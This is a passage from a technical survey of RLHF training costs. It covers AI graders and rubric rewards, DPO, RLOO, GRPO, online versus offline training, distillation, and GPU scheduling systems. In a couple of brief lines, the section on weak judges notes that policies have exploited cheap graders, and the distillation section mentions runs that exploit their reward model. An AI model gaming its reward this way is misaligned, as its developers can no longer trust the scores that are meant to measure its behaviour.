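A reward model trained on stored labels can score any number of rollouts without further labelling. Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. A small PaLM 2 model acted as the judge, giving a probability for each rating from 1 to 10 for every new summary, and the probability-weighted average rating became the reward. 60 percent of the time, people preferred these summaries to those of a policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's labels. This method avoids a reward model going out of date, but the judge has to run for every rollout.

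Rubrics extended the method to more complicated tasks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each criterion in a rubric a weight and calculates the reward from the criteria that an answer meets:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose a rubric for the question about ice gives 3 points for stating that ice is less dense than water, 2 for explaining that water expands as it freezes, and 1 for brevity. A short answer that mentions the density but not the expansion earns 4/6, or 0.67. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

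Developers also use AI graders on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which a mix of checkable problems and rubric-graded questions gave better results than either alone. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that, for many of the coding tasks used to train the lab's November 2026 model, an AI agent graded how the model had approached the problem as well as whether its code passed the tests.

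The cost depends on how often the grader runs and how much it reads. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares several ways of grading groups of eight answers to open-ended questions. The table below scales its token counts to one million rollouts, about as many as Microsoft AI measured in one day of a production run. It uses the Gemini 3 Flash prices above and assumes 90% of tokens are input, for an average price of $0.75 per million tokens.

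| Grading method | Calls per rollout | Tokens per rollout | Cost of a million rollouts | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer alone | 1 | 1,070 | $800 | 56.1–57.4 |
| Compare every pair, all criteria in one call | 3.5 | 8,430 | $6,300 | 62.2 |
| Compare every pair, one call per criterion | 14 | 32,500 | $24,400 | 63.0 |

Comparing answers with each other cost eight times as much as scoring them separately and gave much better results. Judging each criterion in its own call then raised the cost nearly fourfold and added 0.8 points. Using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, at $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens, would reduce all three costs by about 30 percent. If the grader reasoned at greater length, so that output made up 30 percent of the tokens, the Gemini costs would rise by two-thirds.

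These answers were short. If a grader reads 100,000 tokens of an agent's work, the input alone costs 5 cents, or $50,000 for a million rollouts. Checking ten criteria in ten separate calls would raise that to $500,000 unless the provider charged less for repeated text. *RubricEM* avoids the repetition by having the grader score every stage of a rollout in one call, and estimates that this costs 60 to 70 percent less than scoring each rubric point separately.

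Some developers run the grader on their own GPUs. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a run with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four for ordinary training. The paper reports a 33 percent increase in time, but GPU-hours rose 66 percent, from 35.2 to 58.5, because the grader used a GPU of its own. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes much smaller graders, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, whose accuracy depends on precise rubrics.

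Training may also have to wait for the grades. *SeekJudge* (2026) graded while rollouts were still in progress. In runs that taught a model to operate a computer, this cut the overhead, which was mostly waiting for the grader, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round.

Wang and colleagues estimate that running a conventional reward model takes less than a hundredth of the computing needed for a grader of similar size that writes out its reasoning. They trained both kinds on Nvidia's data. The grader was slightly more accurate, scoring 84.2 percent on RM-Bench compared with 82.4 percent for the conventional model, but they considered it much less practical for RLHF.

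### Objections to AI labels

An AI judge may repeat the same mistakes. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as biased but not very noisy. Random human errors partly cancel out when averaged, but averaging repeated AI judgements showed no such benefit in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Averaging 16 judgements gave almost the same agreement with people as averaging four, and both did worse than a single judgement made without random sampling.

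Consistent errors can also distort evaluations. Cui and colleagues found that, across 266 comparisons with other models, their own models had an average win rate of 67 percent when GPT-4 judged and 64 percent when a majority of human judges decided. On one of the three test sets, however, GPT-4 gave 61 percent and people gave 46, and on another GPT-4 gave 57 percent and people gave 68. With Claude 3 as the judge, the average rose to 76 percent, further from the human figure.

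People also have shared biases, so using human labels does not remove the problem. Nvidia's English reward model, trained entirely on human labels, scored a correct answer above an equally concise wrong one 84.6 percent of the time, but 59.8 percent of the time when the wrong answer was longer. Comparing human labels with AI labels can still reveal biases that the two do not share.

The judge may also be weaker than the policy. In 2023, GPT-4's ratings differed most from human ratings on mathematics, logic and code, and when an expert worked out the correct answers, they supported the human ratings. Policies have also exploited cheap graders, as the medical experiments showed. A judge can still be useful without being stronger than the policy. Lee and colleagues made a model more helpful using an exact copy of the starting model as the judge, and people preferred the result to the original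 66 percent of the time. Recognising a good reply can be easier than writing one, but less so when checking an answer requires solving the problem.

Judges have improved considerably since those experiments. On JudgeBench, where guessing would score about 50 percent, GPT-4o scored 59.8 percent and o3-mini scored 86.2 percent at high reasoning effort. Both models are now old. Policies have also improved, so a developer still has to test each new judge on the current policy's answers.

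AI labels may also narrow the range of people whose preferences count. Anthropic's researchers chose the 16 principles themselves, in a way they called ad hoc, and wrote that a larger group should develop such principles in future. Over 95 percent of Skywork's preference pairs are in English. Its labellers followed AI-written guidelines for each pair, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences.

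Human datasets can be narrow in the same way. About 20 people produced most of Anthropic's early data, and Nvidia used thousands of labellers but discarded samples on which they strongly disagreed. Bai and colleagues argue that written principles at least let outsiders see what a developer is training for, whereas nobody can read and summarise tens of thousands of labels. This is an advantage if the developer publishes the principles, though the judge's interpretation of them remains hard to inspect.

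### Work that still goes to people

Both early RLAIF projects used people for the final evaluation. Anthropic collected 18,409 human comparisons to test its models, and Lee and colleagues had three people rate each of about 2,000 sets of answers. A developer who used the same model to label the training data and judge the result could not detect errors that the model made in both tasks.

Companies also pay people to make judgements that automatic tests don't cover. Nvidia asked programmers whether code had enough comments and followed good style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on these labels did poorly on benchmarks that measured only correctness, which suggests the labels measured something different.

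Specialists also write rubrics for graders. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use rubrics guided by subject-matter experts to reward AI agents. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, even where AI labels are cheaper. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, although they had the strongest models available to do it.

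## Cheaper algorithms: DPO, GRPO and others, 2023–2026

Cheap AI labels don't reduce the other large expense in RLHF, the PPO step. From 2023 on, researchers looked for algorithms that could train an equally good policy without some of PPO's four models or without generating new answers. Most of these algorithms drop the critic, which takes up nearly half of PPO's memory when all four models are the same size.

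### Training on the best answer

Rejection sampling is the simplest alternative. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer uses SFT to train the policy on only the highest-scoring one. The method needs no critic, and it needs a reference model only if the developer subtracts a KL penalty before ranking the answers.

The drawback of rejection sampling is that the policy generates four answers but trains on only one. It gets no training signal from the bad answers, and a single scoring error can turn a poor answer into a training example. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the reward model's scores. Performance fell much further with rejection sampling than with a method that learned from every answer. Rejection sampling is still used as one stage in longer pipelines. In DeepSeek R1's pipeline,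 as Lambert describes it, the stage came between two rounds of reinforcement learning.

### DPO: removing the reward model and live generation

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from PPO's objective, the reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β. That problem has an exact solution:

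π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. If β is 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely. Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

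r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a loss for the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(better)/π_ref(better)) − β log(π(worse)/π_ref(worse)))

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the correct answer about ice 20 times as likely as before and the wrong one a twentieth as likely. The logarithms are then 3 and −3, their difference times a β of 0.1 is 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.44. Each pair also changes the weights less as the policy learns to rank it correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate into nonsense.

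DPO removes the critic, the reward model and all generation during training. The reference model only has to process each stored answer once, so a developer can record its probabilities before training and then unload the model. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In exchange, the policy learns only from existing answers. It gets no feedback on its current outputs and cannot use unlabelled prompts.

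### REINFORCE leave-one-out: removing only the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, still had the model generate answers during training but questioned whether the rest of PPO was needed. PPO's safeguards come from robotics and games, where a policy starts by acting at random and one bad update can ruin it. After pretraining and SFT, a language model puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates should be less erratic. In their runs, clipping took effect less than 5 percent of the time, and switching it off did no harm. PPO also reached its highest reward without using the critic's predictions about how unfinished answers would turn out.

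They therefore went back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and treated a whole answer as one action. In the leave-one-out version (RLOO), the policy writes k answers to each prompt, and the advantage of each is

reward − average reward of the other k − 1 answers

The four answers that scored 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0 get advantages of 0.8, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.8. Every answer contributes to the update, and the other answers' rewards replace the critic's estimate of the expected reward. The remaining policy, reward model and reference model need 140 GB of memory at 7 billion parameters. But RLOO needs at least two answers per prompt, and it gives every token in an answer the same credit.

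The tests used OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's assistant conversations, with models of about 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated each policy's answer above a reference answer from the dataset.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Assistant (Pythia) | Assistant (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers | 78% | 44% | 64% |
| Rejection sampling, four answers | 73% | 42% | 63% |
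| DPO | 67% | 39% | 62% |
| PPO | 68% | 29% | 32% |

The PPO figures probably understate what PPO can do. The Llama model trained with it wrote an average of 17 tokens per answer, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. Other researchers have since tuned PPO to beat DPO on the same conversations. RLOO's lead over rejection sampling is better evidence, because both methods used the same reward model and the same number of answers.

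### GRPO and its groups of answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The DeepSeek team dropped the critic because it is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train, since it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

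GRPO also has the policy write a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For the four answers above, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are the RLOO values multiplied by a constant. Lambert explains that GRPO otherwise differs from RLOO mainly because it keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

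If all four answers score 0.6, every advantage is 0, so the policy has used GPU time to generate them without learning which one to make more likely. This happens often when rewards can only be 1 or 0. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question it gets right 90 percent of the time, that is 66 percent of groups of four and 19 percent of groups of 16. The mathematics training in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, a rule from a GRPO variant called DAPO. To fill a batch under this rule, a developer has to generate extra groups.

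Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so RLHF loses few groups this way. Near-ties cause a related problem. Scores of 0.612, 0.608, 0.604 and 0.600 produce the same four advantages as scores of 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0, although the differences are a hundredth of the size and may be only noise in the reward model. A variant called Dr. GRPO avoids this by not dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

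DeepSeek used groups of 64 answers, each up to 1,024 tokens long, on about 144,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH test. GRPO became the usual choice for open models after DeepSeek R1. It has mostly been used for RLVR, often with only the policy in memory.

### What offline training gives up

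DPO saves the most because it trains offline, on stored answers. Three comparisons from 2024 tested whether this makes the final model worse.

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the effect most cleanly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained policies with IPO, a close relative of DPO, and changed only where the answers came from. The offline version used the answers in the dataset. In the online version, the current policy wrote new answers, and a preference model trained on the same dataset ranked them. A separate "gold" preference model judged the results.

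On all four datasets, the online policies reached higher peak performance and were generally better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The gap was widest for summaries and helpful conversation. Tang and colleagues searched over settings for the offline method but used one fixed set for the online method, so any advantage from tuning went to the offline method.

Neither the variety nor the quality of the stored answers convincingly explained the gap between online and offline training, and larger policies did not close it. Offline policies were better at picking the preferred answer from a stored pair, but they wrote worse answers. Offline training improved when the stored answers came from a model close to the starting policy, which is roughly what happens in the early stages of online training.

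*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how DPO can go wrong when it trains on stored pairs. Suppose the reference model writes answers 1 and 2 half the time each and never writes answer 3, and the only label says that 1 is better than 2. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the policy stops writing answer 2, so a policy that writes answer 1 a tenth of the time and answer 3 the rest of the time minimizes the loss. PPO can't learn that policy, because the KL penalty for an answer that the reference model never writes is infinite.

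They found a similar weakness in real data. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, which had never seen answers like those in a safety dataset, gave safe answers 55 percent of the time after DPO and 99.5 percent after PPO. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's figure to 72 percent, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 96 percent. Iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new answers between rounds and a reward model labels them, reached 99.9 percent, but its answers remained much less helpful than PPO's.

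The differences were small in ordinary conversation and large in programming.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies preferred to the dataset's chosen reply (7 billion parameters) | – | 55% | 55% | 57% |
| Competition-level problems solved in APPS (34 billion) | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Problems solved in CodeContest (34 billion) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

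GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better in 42 percent of direct comparisons and DPO's in 30 percent, and the rest were ties. The programming rewards came from test results, so those two rows concern RLVR rather than human preferences. PPO's programming results also depended on careful tuning. On introductory APPS problems, a first version of PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6 to 18.0 percent, and Xu and colleagues needed larger batches and two other changes to raise it to 44.4 percent. At 7 billion parameters, even tuned PPO did slightly worse than SFT.

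*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the broadest comparison, found a smaller gap. It trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from one dataset of votes by Chatbot Arena users, on which DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four, the two methods were within a point of each other.

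The choice of data mattered more, as DPO's average score varied by 6.3 points across the five datasets. On the best one, UltraFeedback, DPO raised the model's score from 56.8 to 61.0 and PPO raised it to 62.2, so DPO achieved nearly four-fifths of PPO's improvement. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO reached 62.8.

One advantage of PPO over DPO is that it can train on prompts without labelled answers. Ivison and colleagues raised a model's GSM8K score from 46 to 62 percent by using the benchmark's training questions as prompts, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Mixing mathematics and coding prompts into general training did not improve performance overall.

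### When a critic is worth its cost

RLOO and GRPO keep live generation, so they need a different comparison. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, November 2026) reports more than 1,200 training runs comparing GRPO with PPO, 96 of them with language models. The team, at Scale AI, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks in a computer terminal, which could take up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. The other runs used small simulated control tasks. All the rewards came from automatic checks.

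The trade-off is between noise and bias. An update based on a few rollouts is noisy, and a critic reduces the noise. But the critic's predictions are partly wrong, which pushes every update in a slightly wrong direction. Larger batches average out noise and leave the bias in place. Wei and colleagues describe how well an update points in the best direction with

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of rollouts in the batch, ν is the noise, and c is how well the method's average update is aimed, with 1 as perfect. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 200, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 128 rollouts, PPO scores 0.50 and GRPO 0.34. With 2,048, PPO scores 0.76 and GRPO 0.82. The lines cross at about 1,200.

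In the training runs, PPO led with small batches, and GRPO caught up or moved ahead with larger ones. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO had caught up or moved ahead by a batch size of 1,024. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up when tasks were longer. In one control task, it overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic. This happened at a batch size of 4 when an attempt lasted 5 actions, at 256 when it lasted 25, and at 65,536 when it lasted 200. De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) also found that methods without a critic fell behind PPO on control tasks, except short ones.

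On terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Generation took about 80 percent of GRPO's GPU-hours, so PPO saved more compute by needing a quarter of the rollouts than its critic used. At a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less compute.

These critics were given the reference solution to each mathematics problem and the hidden tests for each terminal task, which is help that an RLHF critic usually lacks. A question like the one about ice has no answer key, so a critic would probably be less accurate and harder to justify. Chat answers are also like the mathematics answers in that they are short and get a single score. On the mathematics problems, GRPO caught up with the stronger versions of PPO at batches of 256 to 1,024, a range that includes InstructGPT's batch of 512. The terminal results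 came from one training run per setting.

### Distilling specialists into one model

By 2026, several leading developers had replaced a single reinforcement learning stage for all fields with a method Lambert calls multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). They copy a shared SFT model and turn each copy into a specialist in one field through separate fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single student model then learns from all the specialists. Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's latest GPT models have used it too.

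"On-policy" means that the student generates the answers during this last stage. The specialist for that kind of prompt then computes its own probability for every token in each answer. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the specialist gives it 0.03, the update makes that token less likely. A 20-token answer therefore provides 20 separate corrections, whereas RLOO or GRPO would give all 20 tokens the same advantage. This stage needs no reward model or critic.

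By the rule used for PPO, a distillation step takes about 10N operations per token when the specialist and student each have N parameters: 2N to generate, 2N for the specialist to read the answer, and 6N to train. GRPO with a reward model and a reference model takes 12N, so the saving per step is modest and any large saving has to come from needing fewer steps. The developer must also train every specialist with reinforcement learning first, and the total compute may exceed that of one combined run. However, teams can train specialists at the same time, and a run that collapses or exploits its reward model spoils one specialist instead of the whole model. Developers can also confine RLHF to the conversation specialist, but the student will copy any unwanted behavior that specialist learned.

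### Is live generation worth its price?

Researchers broadly agree that online training gives better results, but they disagree about how much better and whether the same money would do more elsewhere. The three comparisons from 2024 don't settle this, because none used equal budgets for both methods. Tang and colleagues matched policies by KL divergence, and Ivison and colleagues did not measure what either method cost.

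*Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimated the compute needed for safety training and found that DPO took twice as many FLOP as SFT and online DPO took 688 times as many. Online training cut the share of harmful answers from 25.7 to 17.1 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 10.8 to 4.8 percent for a Qwen model of similar size. The factor of 688 is a poor guide to ordinary runs. Reaching it would take about a thousand sampled answers per training example, assuming 4N operations per token to write and score each answer, or software that reprocesses the whole text for every new token. Deng and colleagues also tried a compromise in which a small classifier uses the model's internal activations to adjust how much each stored pair counts as training proceeds. This took 2.1 times as many FLOP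 as SFT and brought the harmful shares down to 21.4 and 5.9 percent.

Timings that Mei and colleagues published for 7-billion-parameter models suggest a more typical difference in training time. Adding up the time for the calls each method needs gives about 32 seconds for 512 answers with DPO, 84 with GRPO and 115 with PPO. Generating answers during training therefore makes it take roughly three times as long per answer, and the ratio is higher when answers are long.

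Live generation is hard to justify for tone, format and general helpfulness if the developer has good pairs written by a model close to the policy. DPO then delivers most of the improvement, and buying better pairs is likely to help more than changing the algorithm. Nvidia's 2023 result could support a stronger case against live generation, because an offline method matched PPO in conversation with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Live generation is much easier to justify in programming and mathematics, where the policy has to find solutions that the stored data may not contain, and in safety training when the stored answers look unlike the policy's own. All these comparisons used models that are now old and small. Large developers also already run generation for RLVR, so adding preference prompts costs them less than building a system for RLHF alone.

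The table compares the methods at 7 billion parameters per model. The memory figures include only weights and training state. The times are estimates from the same timings and exclude the time spent producing DPO's stored answers.

| Method | Models in memory | Generates during training? | Data | Time per 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy (112 GB) | No | Example answers | 25 seconds |
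| DPO | Policy, reference (126 GB) | No | Preference pairs | 32 seconds |
| Rejection sampling, best of four | Policy, reward model (126 GB) | Yes | Prompts and a reward model | 58 seconds |
| On-policy distillation | Student, one specialist (126 GB) | Yes | Prompts and trained specialists | 77 seconds |
| RLOO or GRPO | Policy, reference, reward model (140 GB) | Yes, several answers per prompt | Prompts and a reward model or automatic check | 84 seconds |
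| PPO | Policy, critic, reference, reward model (252 GB) | Yes | Prompts and a reward model or automatic check | 115 seconds |

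## Sharing GPUs between generation and training, 2023–2026

The times in the last table assume colocated placement, in which all the models share the same GPUs and take turns. Separate placement instead gives each model its own GPUs, but many of those GPUs are idle for part of every step because scoring needs finished answers and training needs scores.

Developers have built systems to reduce this waste, and report that they run 1.05 to 20 times as fast as older ones. Most of these systems are synchronous: each training step waits for its own rollouts, so the policy learns only from answers it has just generated. Asynchronous systems let generation run ahead of training, which avoids much of the waiting but trains the policy on older answers. Qin, He and colleagues (2025) write in *Seer* that many practitioners still preferred synchronous training because it gave better convergence and steadier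 rewards.

### One step under each placement

Mei and colleagues' timings for 7-billion-parameter models on 16 H100s give a rough timeline of one PPO step. In the separate version below, eight GPUs hold the policy and the reference model, and the other eight hold the critic and the reward model. The table is based on the assumption that every call takes twice as long on half as many GPUs.

| Stage | Colocated: all 16 GPUs | Separate: policy and reference (8 GPUs) | Separate: critic and reward model (8 GPUs) |
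|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0–44 seconds | 0–88 seconds | Idle |
| Scoring | 44–66 seconds, one model at a time | 88–104 seconds, then idle | 88–117 seconds |
| Training | 66–115 seconds, policy then critic | 117–166 seconds | 117–165 seconds |

Separate placement takes 166 seconds instead of 115, and the GPUs are idle 31 percent of the time. But real calls rarely run twice as fast on twice as many GPUs, because the GPUs exchange more data and each gets a smaller part of the batch, which makes generation less efficient. Separate placement would be faster if halving the GPUs made each call take less than 38 percent longer.

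Sheng and colleagues found this reversal in RLHF tests with a fixed batch of 1,024 prompts. With 16 to 64 GPUs, colocating all four models was fastest. With 34-billion-parameter models on 96 or 128 GPUs, an even split like the one in the table was better. With 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, it was best to give each model its own GPUs: 64 for the policy, 32 for the critic and 16 for each of the other two.

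A larger cluster finishes sooner but usually costs more per answer. Each GPU in Sheng and colleagues' largest cluster ran at about 67 percent of the speed of one in their smallest, so the same training took about 1.5 times as many GPU-hours. Mei and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GPU memory that gradients and optimiser data fill. They found that adding GPUs brings diminishing returns when that share is below 60 percent.

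### OpenRLHF and sleep mode

OpenRLHF originally separated the work even further by giving generation its own GPUs, where a second copy of the policy's weights ran in vLLM, an open program built for fast generation. In Hu and colleagues' test with 7-billion-parameter models, the policy, the critic and vLLM had four GPUs each, and the reference and reward models had two each. Only vLLM's four GPUs were busy during generation, which took 263 of the step's 471 seconds, and only eight were busy during training. By these figures, about 60 percent of the GPU time went unused.

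Although OpenRLHF left some GPUs idle, it ran 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as a tuned version of DeepSpeed-Chat, which keeps all the models on the same GPUs. Hu and colleagues credit vLLM's fast generation and the larger batches that fit in memory when the models are on separate GPUs.

Colocation no longer means giving up that software. OpenRLHF's *Architecture Foundation*, part of the project's current documentation, recommends colocation for most workloads and estimates that systems without it waste roughly half their GPU time. OpenRLHF now has a "sleep mode", in which vLLM releases its GPU memory to the training software when generation ends and takes it back after the update. According to a vLLM guide, the two programs can then pass the new weights through the memory of a GPU they share, instead of sending them between GPUs.

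### Different splits for generation and training

A large model has to be spread over several GPUs, and there are three common ways to do it. Tensor parallelism cuts every layer into pieces, one per GPU, and the GPUs exchange partial results at each layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers. Data parallelism makes several copies of the model, and each copy handles part of the batch.

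Training splits a model into many pieces so that its gradients and optimiser data fit in memory. It also processes whole answers at once, so the GPUs do plenty of arithmetic between exchanges. Generation stores no gradients or optimiser data and repeats the exchanges for every token, so it tends to run faster with fewer pieces and more copies of the model. In one test, Sheng and colleagues trained with each model in eight pieces. Using two pieces for generation instead of eight cut generation time by 60 percent for a 7-billion-parameter policy. For a 13-billion-parameter policy, four pieces worked best and cut it by 36 percent.

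Changing from one split to the other, called resharding, means moving weights at every step. A policy with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of weights. Sheng and colleagues write that the transfer can take up to 36.4 percent of the step when generation and training run on different GPUs. The share is smaller when the rest of the step takes longer. In Hu and colleagues' timings for a policy of the same size, the transfer took 112 seconds of a 75-minute step, or 2.5 percent.

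HybridFlow, a system Sheng and colleagues released as verl, reshards without storing a second copy of any weights. Suppose four GPUs each hold a quarter of the policy for training, and generation needs two copies of the policy, each split into halves. The obvious assignment puts one copy on GPUs 1 and 2. GPU 2 then needs the second half of the model, but its training quarter belongs to the first half, so it must keep that quarter in extra memory until training resumes.

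HybridFlow puts one copy of the model on GPUs 1 and 3 and the other on GPUs 2 and 4. GPUs 1 and 2 then both need the first half of the model. Each already has one of the two quarters in that half, so they only have to send each other the quarter they have. Each GPU receives a quarter of the model instead of three-quarters. With 70-billion-parameter models, HybridFlow cut the transition time by up to 78 seconds, or 89 percent, compared with OpenRLHF.

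Across whole PPO steps, HybridFlow averaged 3.25 times the throughput of OpenRLHF and 3.67 times that of DeepSpeed-Chat. Across all algorithms, its reported throughput was 1.53 to 20.57 times that of other systems. The highest figure comes from a comparison with NeMo-Aligner, which had no key-value cache. The lowest comes from a comparison with OpenRLHF on 128 GPUs, using 7-billion-parameter models and an algorithm without a critic.

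### A plan for each call

HybridFlow assigns GPUs to each model, while Mei and colleagues' ReaL assigns them separately for each of the six model calls in a PPO step. ReaL also chooses how to split the model across those GPUs for each call, and moves weights between GPUs when the next call needs a different layout. On 64 GPUs, there are more than 10¹⁶ possible plans. ReaL times individual layers for a few minutes, uses the results to predict how long any plan would take, and searches for a fast plan by randomly changing the settings for one call at a time. The predictions were off by up to 25 percent but ranked the tested plans in the right order.

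The best plan depends on the sizes of the models. When the policy and the critic both had 7 billion parameters, ReaL trained them at the same time on separate GPUs. When the policy had 70 billion, ReaL trained them one after the other on all the GPUs, because the smaller critic would otherwise have finished early and left its GPUs idle.

ReaL reached up to 3.58 times the throughput of other open systems. Mei and colleagues also compared it with their own plan, which gives every model the layout commonly used in pretraining. The average gain over that plan was 54 percent, rising to 81 percent when the texts grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The researchers name CUDA Graphs, which speed up generation under any plan, as a key contributor, so better planning explains only part of the gain. ReaL's search also requires a rough estimate of answer length.

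### Stragglers

In synchronous training, a single straggler, meaning a rollout that takes much longer than the rest of its batch, delays the whole step. Answer lengths are often hard to predict. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing RLHF Training for Large Language Models with Stage Fusion*, studied a million chatbot conversations and found that, for each model, one answer in a thousand was more than ten times as long as the median. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 answers has a 63 percent chance of including at least one this long.

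Reasoning models produce more stragglers. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.2 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to mathematics problems ran past 16,000 tokens. At that rate, about 94 percent of batches of 128 contain at least one such answer. Depending on the length limit, the GPUs spent 46 to 82 percent of generation time on a single remaining answer. In one setting, the arithmetic each GPU did per second fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level.

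Some answers finish late because they start late. Qin and colleagues examined a generation stage in which a 72-billion-parameter model answered questions about images and text for an AI judge to grade. As the answers grew, their caches filled the GPU memory, so the software interrupted running answers 13,686 times. The last 5 percent of answers to finish had started, on average, 42 percent of the way through the stage. Each group of GPUs running a copy of the model was idle for an average of 26 minutes.

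Seer generates one answer to each prompt early and uses its length to predict the lengths of the others, since answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in length. It then starts the work it expects to take longest first and moves unfinished answers to less busy GPUs. In this run and two RLVR runs on mathematics, better scheduling raised generation throughput by 27 to 56 percent over verl.

RLHFuse, Zhong and colleagues' system, scores finished answers on GPUs that would otherwise sit idle while the last answers are generated. It worked best when it waited until about a fifth of the answers were unfinished, moved those to a few GPUs and started scoring the finished ones on the rest.

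RLHFuse also fills gaps during training. In a pipeline with N stages and M small batches, each GPU is idle for (N − 1)/(N − 1 + M) of the time, because it has to wait for data to reach its layers. With 8 stages and 8 batches, each GPU is idle 47 percent of the time. RLHFuse runs the critic's training through the same GPUs in the opposite direction, so that each model trains in the other's gaps. With a 65-billion-parameter policy and a 33-billion-parameter critic, training both took no longer than training the policy alone.

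On 256 GPUs, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens, RLHFuse had 2.5 to 3.7 times the throughput of DeepSpeed-Chat and 1.4 to 2.4 times that of ReaL. Zhong and colleagues also tested the same software without the overlapping, and RLHFuse had 1.2 to 1.4 times its throughput.

Overlapping helps less in newer runs. GRPO has no critic to run on idle GPUs, and *RollPacker* (2025) reports that scoring by the reward and reference models typically takes less than 15 percent of the time for reasoning models. That is too little work to keep the other GPUs busy while the longest answers finish. *RollPacker* instead groups prompts with long answers into a few steps so that the other steps finish quickly.

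### Speculative decoding

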